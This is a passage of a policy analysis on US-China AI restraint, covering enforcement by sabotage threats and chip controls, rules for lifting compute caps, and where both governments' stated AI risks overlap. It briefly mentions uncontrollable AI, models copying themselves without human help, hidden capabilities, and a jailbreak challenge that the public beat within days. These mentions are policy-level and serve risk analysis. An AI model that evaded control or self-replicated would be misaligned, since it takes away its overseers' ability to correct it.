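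If the risk is lower, at 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the start, but both sides gain so little from avoiding a race that adequate monitoring is worth its cost for only 0.1 months. A threat to restart therefore works best between governments that fear the race a good deal but think they might survive it.

### Chip controls and states outside the agreement

Washington could also answer a Chinese breach by cutting off chips, if it was still supplying them. This is less dangerous than sabotage but slow, because the cheater keeps the chips it already has. Controls would be more useful before a breach. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what a restriction on chips might do, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9, so keeping methods secret could delay the follower more than restricting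 hardware. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost, and Beijing might refuse an agreement that came with tighter controls.

Chip controls are better suited to states that stay outside the treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, proposes that members refuse to sell these states advanced chips or the machines that make them. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services and offer access to supervised computing clusters to any state that joined. If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, members would first impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware.

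Most countries depend on trade with the United States or China and could not make the best chips themselves, so the early steps are believable if those two countries act together. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other states deal with a country that seeks a dangerous technology. North Korea is a discouraging example because it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. MIRI also admits that members might abandon the agreement and race if they were unsure they could stop an outsider.

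These measures would be much weaker against the United States or China, the treaty's two leaders. The draft requires a withdrawing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large computing clusters, and lets the others act against it afterwards if it races to develop AI. A government that left in order to race would be unlikely to help dismantle its own data centres, and seizing American or Chinese hardware by force would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

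### Threats of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying openly on sabotage. Under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded. The rivals might secretly corrupt a training run or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The three thought this already described relations between the AI powers, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

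A country too afraid of the race to rejoin it could still carry out this threat, which would also work without a treaty or shared values. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the threat slows development peacefully only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. Someone who had not understood it could cross a line by accident. They also expect such deterrence to be temporary, since better chips and methods would make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find. They accept that a race without deterrence also risks war.

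Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they say this could change if one side saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again to prevent a permanent defeat. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes so many of the world's advanced chips and Washington and Beijing already dispute its status.

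A threat to bomb data centres is least believable early on, when an attack might achieve its purpose with tolerable consequences, and most believable in a crisis, when an attack could start a nuclear war. A threat of covert cyberattacks is more believable, but a government that suffered one might not know whether its rival was enforcing an agreement or preparing to win the AI race.

Plan A tries to make destroying data centres less likely to lead to war. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its data centres as it left so that the other could not seize them. Both would then use stored chips, in roughly the proportions they held before the deal. According to Forethought, the chips in each country's data centres would also need regular coded messages from the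 other country to keep running.

Davidson mainly doubts whether a government would actually destroy its rival's data centres after a breach. In a nuclear standoff, each side holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate. By the same reasoning, China might spare American data centres in order to keep its own. An exchange of attacks could also leave China further behind. Davidson's figures for 2040 give it a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both had to rely on their stored chips. The attacks would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild, and by then these might make up most of the economy.

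Davidson suggests that governments could eventually let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a breach, without human approval. That would make the threat believable and the response fast, but it would make a false alarm much more dangerous, because American and Chinese officials would have no time to use their incident channel before the bombs fell.

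## Would disagreement about values return when restraint has to end?

Even if Washington and Beijing both kept to an AI pause, they would eventually have to decide when to develop more capable AI again. They can stop as soon as both think the present pace is too dangerous, but to restart together they have to agree on what counts as safe, and perhaps on who will benefit. Someone who believes that restraint needs shared values could therefore accept that hostile states have kept limits on warships and nuclear weapons, and still expect an AI pause to fail at this point. The older treaties offer little guidance because the parties were not limiting nuclear weapons only until the weapons became safe.

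### Seven ways to end a limit

Finke compares seven rules for relaxing a cap on the computing power that companies may use to train a model. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed on to the cap and would raise it in steps. It rates each rule on four criteria: accuracy (how well the rule tracks the real danger), verifiability (how easily everyone can tell that the parties have met it), how much freedom it leaves each government, and whether similar rules have worked in earlier treaties. The ratings are Finke's own judgements.

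| Rule for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the cap stays until all parties agree to lift it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Any party may leave after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
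| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body proposes the rule later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to check, and treaties often contain one. But AI may be just as dangerous when the date arrives, and companies that expect the cap to lapse can spend the final months preparing for much larger training runs. A right to leave protects a government that changes its mind, though other members may dispute its reasons. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing American hostility, and many members still do not recognise its departure.

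A period without AI incidents is a weak test for lifting the cap, because models below the cap could behave well while larger ones would not. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. Finke cites a database that lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a strict version of this rule might never be satisfied. The high rating for verifiability also looks generous, since Finke admits it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

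A global project would let its members stop competing and spend more on safety. It would also need perhaps more cooperation than states have ever managed, and a country whose membership was essential could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

Progress in preparedness tracks the danger best but is hard to define. A panel of experts could estimate the chance that unrestricted development would cause human extinction within, for example, 25 years. A government might reject the estimate because it worried more about unemployment than the panel did, or was willing to accept more risk. The panel could instead judge specific technical tests, but these can mislead. Testers once spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within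 five days.

Finke recommends combining three of the rules. The cap would last five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. Any party could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke models this on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict, then agreed on limits two years later in Montreal. Finke would impose the limits first, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

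Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion because he assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. But in September 2026, leaders in both countries were publicly dismissing the existential danger. Less fearful governments would care more about their freedom and about simple, familiar rules, so a plain expiry date is the most likely of the seven options to appear in a real agreement.

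### An expiry date or a safety standard

An invented example shows how the effect of a disagreement depends on which of these rules is used. Suppose that restarting now would bring a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that safety research halves that chance every year. A government values a successful restart at 1 and a catastrophe at −99. Restarting becomes worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe falls below 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent, which first happens in year 5. The table changes one assumption at a time.

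| The government's position | Risk it will accept | First year it would restart |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1% | 5 |
| It counts a catastrophe as a loss of only 19, perhaps because it cares less about future generations | 5% | 3 |
| It thinks the risk is a quarter as high | 1% | 3 |
| It expects only a quarter of the gain | 0.25% | 7 |

The second row shows a disagreement about values, the third about facts, and the fourth about shares of the gain. Governments in the second and third rows behave the same way, so a rival could not tell from behaviour alone whether a government was reckless or optimistic. Better evidence might persuade an optimistic government to wait, but it would not persuade a reckless one. The government in the fourth row would restart in year 5 if its rival could credibly promise it a full share of the gain.

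Suppose one government wants to restart in year 5 and the other in year 3, and they sign a cap that expires in year 4. They have to agree on a year, but not on a definition of safety. The disagreement returns when the cautious government asks for an extension. If the other refuses, the cap ends while the risk is still 1.25 per cent, which the cautious government considers too high.

If both governments had to agree that a safety standard had been met, the cautious one could instead keep the cap until year 5 by withholding its consent. A deadlock therefore favors the impatient government under an expiry date and the cautious one under a joint standard. Both would see this before signing, so they might argue about which rule to adopt.

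The joint standard also rewards dishonesty. A government that expected only a quarter of the gain would want the cap to last until year 7. Since only safety objections would count, it could present its complaint about shares as a safety concern. This would work only as long as its rival was willing to wait, because the rival could leave with four months' notice.

Finke points out that an accurate standard for ending restraint requires the parties to agree on why they limited AI, as well as on the limits themselves. That removes the main attraction of an incompletely theorized agreement, which is that the parties don't have to agree on their reasons. If Washington had signed because it feared losing control of AI and Beijing because it feared falling behind, a breakthrough in controlling AI would resolve only Washington's fear. An expiry date lets each side keep its own reason for longer.

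Even if a dispute broke out in year 4, the earlier years of restraint would still have some value, particularly if researchers had used them well. The end of a treaty also does not always start a race at once, as the United States and Russia have shown since New START expired. The greater danger may be that a government that expects to lose the argument about restarting development has less reason to sign in the first place.

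### Dangers that both governments name

The two governments' joint commitments reveal little about what they fear. In September 2026, the White House and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), both announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, but neither named any risks.

Their separate policy documents are more specific. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, warns that frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee updated that September, includes the same dangers and also warns that people could lose control of AI. The American plan calls for research on controlling AI, but its full title, which begins with "Winning the Race",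 presents AI development as a competition.

Official statements since then have followed the same pattern. After the leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue. In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump that they should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

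The overlap is clearest where the danger comes from a third party. Neither government gains if a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus. They have said much less to each other about dangers from their own companies and armed forces, which a slowdown would have to restrain.

### Where their positions part

The two governments may describe their shared principle on military use differently. Bessent announced an agreement on human involvement, but Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting mentions only Xi's broader remark about human control. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security emphasises adopting the technology. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A government can keep a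 human in charge and still want the most capable weapons, and the competition for those weapons is mainly about power.

Surveillance and censorship involve a disagreement about values. Since 2023 China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". In its 2025 plan, the American government accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and tells federal agencies to buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias". A Chinese regulator might call a chatbot unsafe for criticising the Communist Party, while an American official might call it biased if it couldn't. They could never agree on a restart standard that covered political speech. But they could still test whether a model helps people make nerve gas, because that test need not cover what the model says about Tiananmen Square.

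China and the United States disagree less about open models than one might expect. Almost all Chinese models are open, meaning that anyone can download and modify them, and the American plan also praises open models for their "geostrategic value". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) nevertheless warn in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Beijing would see American pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. That dispute would be about market share. There is also the factual question of whether developers can make safeguards that survive once users can alter a model, and nobody has yet done so.

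The argument over export controls is mostly about who gets ahead. Bessent thinks American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, AsiaOne reported.

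These controls affect what each country could expect from a restart. A UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If a cap expired with those shares unchanged, American companies would restart with about five times as much computing power as Chinese companies. Beijing could therefore want to wait, or demand chips in return for its consent, even if it accepted every American claim about safety.

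The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. In July 2025, China published a plan that gave the UN a leading role. Two months later, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the United States sent a senior adviser who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai.

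This quarrel is partly about national sovereignty and partly about influence. It would complicate Finke's plan for a new organisation, because the United States is unlikely to trust one based in Shanghai and China is unlikely to trust one led by the United States. A small joint commission like the Soviet-American one in Geneva would avoid this problem, but it would have no independent member to break a tie.

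### Is the overlap enough for narrow limits?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, makes the optimistic case. It identifies four dangers that worry very different governments: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. According to the article, agreement is also forming on how to respond. Officials in several countries use or are considering a threshold of around 10²⁶ operations to identify the most powerful models. Many want developers to test these models before release and report serious incidents quickly. Governments also began with narrow, practical rules in aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, and built on them later.

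The American side of this agreement is weaker than the article suggests. The threshold comes from a draft bill in Congress, and the incident rules come from California and New York. Trump's June 2026 executive order, which the article presents as a move towards testing before release, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access, and they can decline. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing. A threshold also does not restrain anyone by itself, and the proposed threshold is a hundred times higher than the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training altogether.

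Even so, a narrow rule about releasing models would avoid much of the trouble over restarting. If a developer had to show that a model could not help someone make a pathogen, the restriction on that model would end once the developer had shown this, and governments would not need to choose a date for everyone to restart. Finke suggests a similar approach to development, with limits on specific abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human help. These limits might never need relaxing, because they would apply only to dangerous systems. But researchers don't yet have reliable ways to measure these abilities when a developer wants to hide them. A rule on release would also let companies keep building more capable models in private.

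MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want something more modest than any of these limits. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation and do not think it should aim even at shared norms. Export controls, access to American models and China's policy on open models would stay off the agenda. Red lines and restrictions on release might come later, once the two sides trusted each other more.

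They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Each government would adopt a precaution because it thought doing so was worthwhile, even if the other did not. Their example is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had made its policy depend on the other's.

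This approach needs no inspectors or penalties, so it avoids most of the obstacles to a treaty. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials also think talks would give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses. That could make Beijing reluctant to talk, for the same reason that governments resist inspectors.

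Parallel action cannot produce a slowdown that each country would accept only if the other slowed down too. If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, they would exchange useful advice and keep racing. Parallel action could do more in an assurance game, where learning that a rival takes the danger seriously might be enough to make a government hold back. Experts who had spent years comparing tests would also be better prepared to write a restart standard. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go further, constraining Chinese development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Beijing would have little reason to accept such uneven terms.

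The exchange would also depend on who attends. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic. China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want both sides to send senior officials together with technical experts, and to keep chips out of the discussion. That will be difficult if the current talks remain part of the trade consultations, where they began in September.
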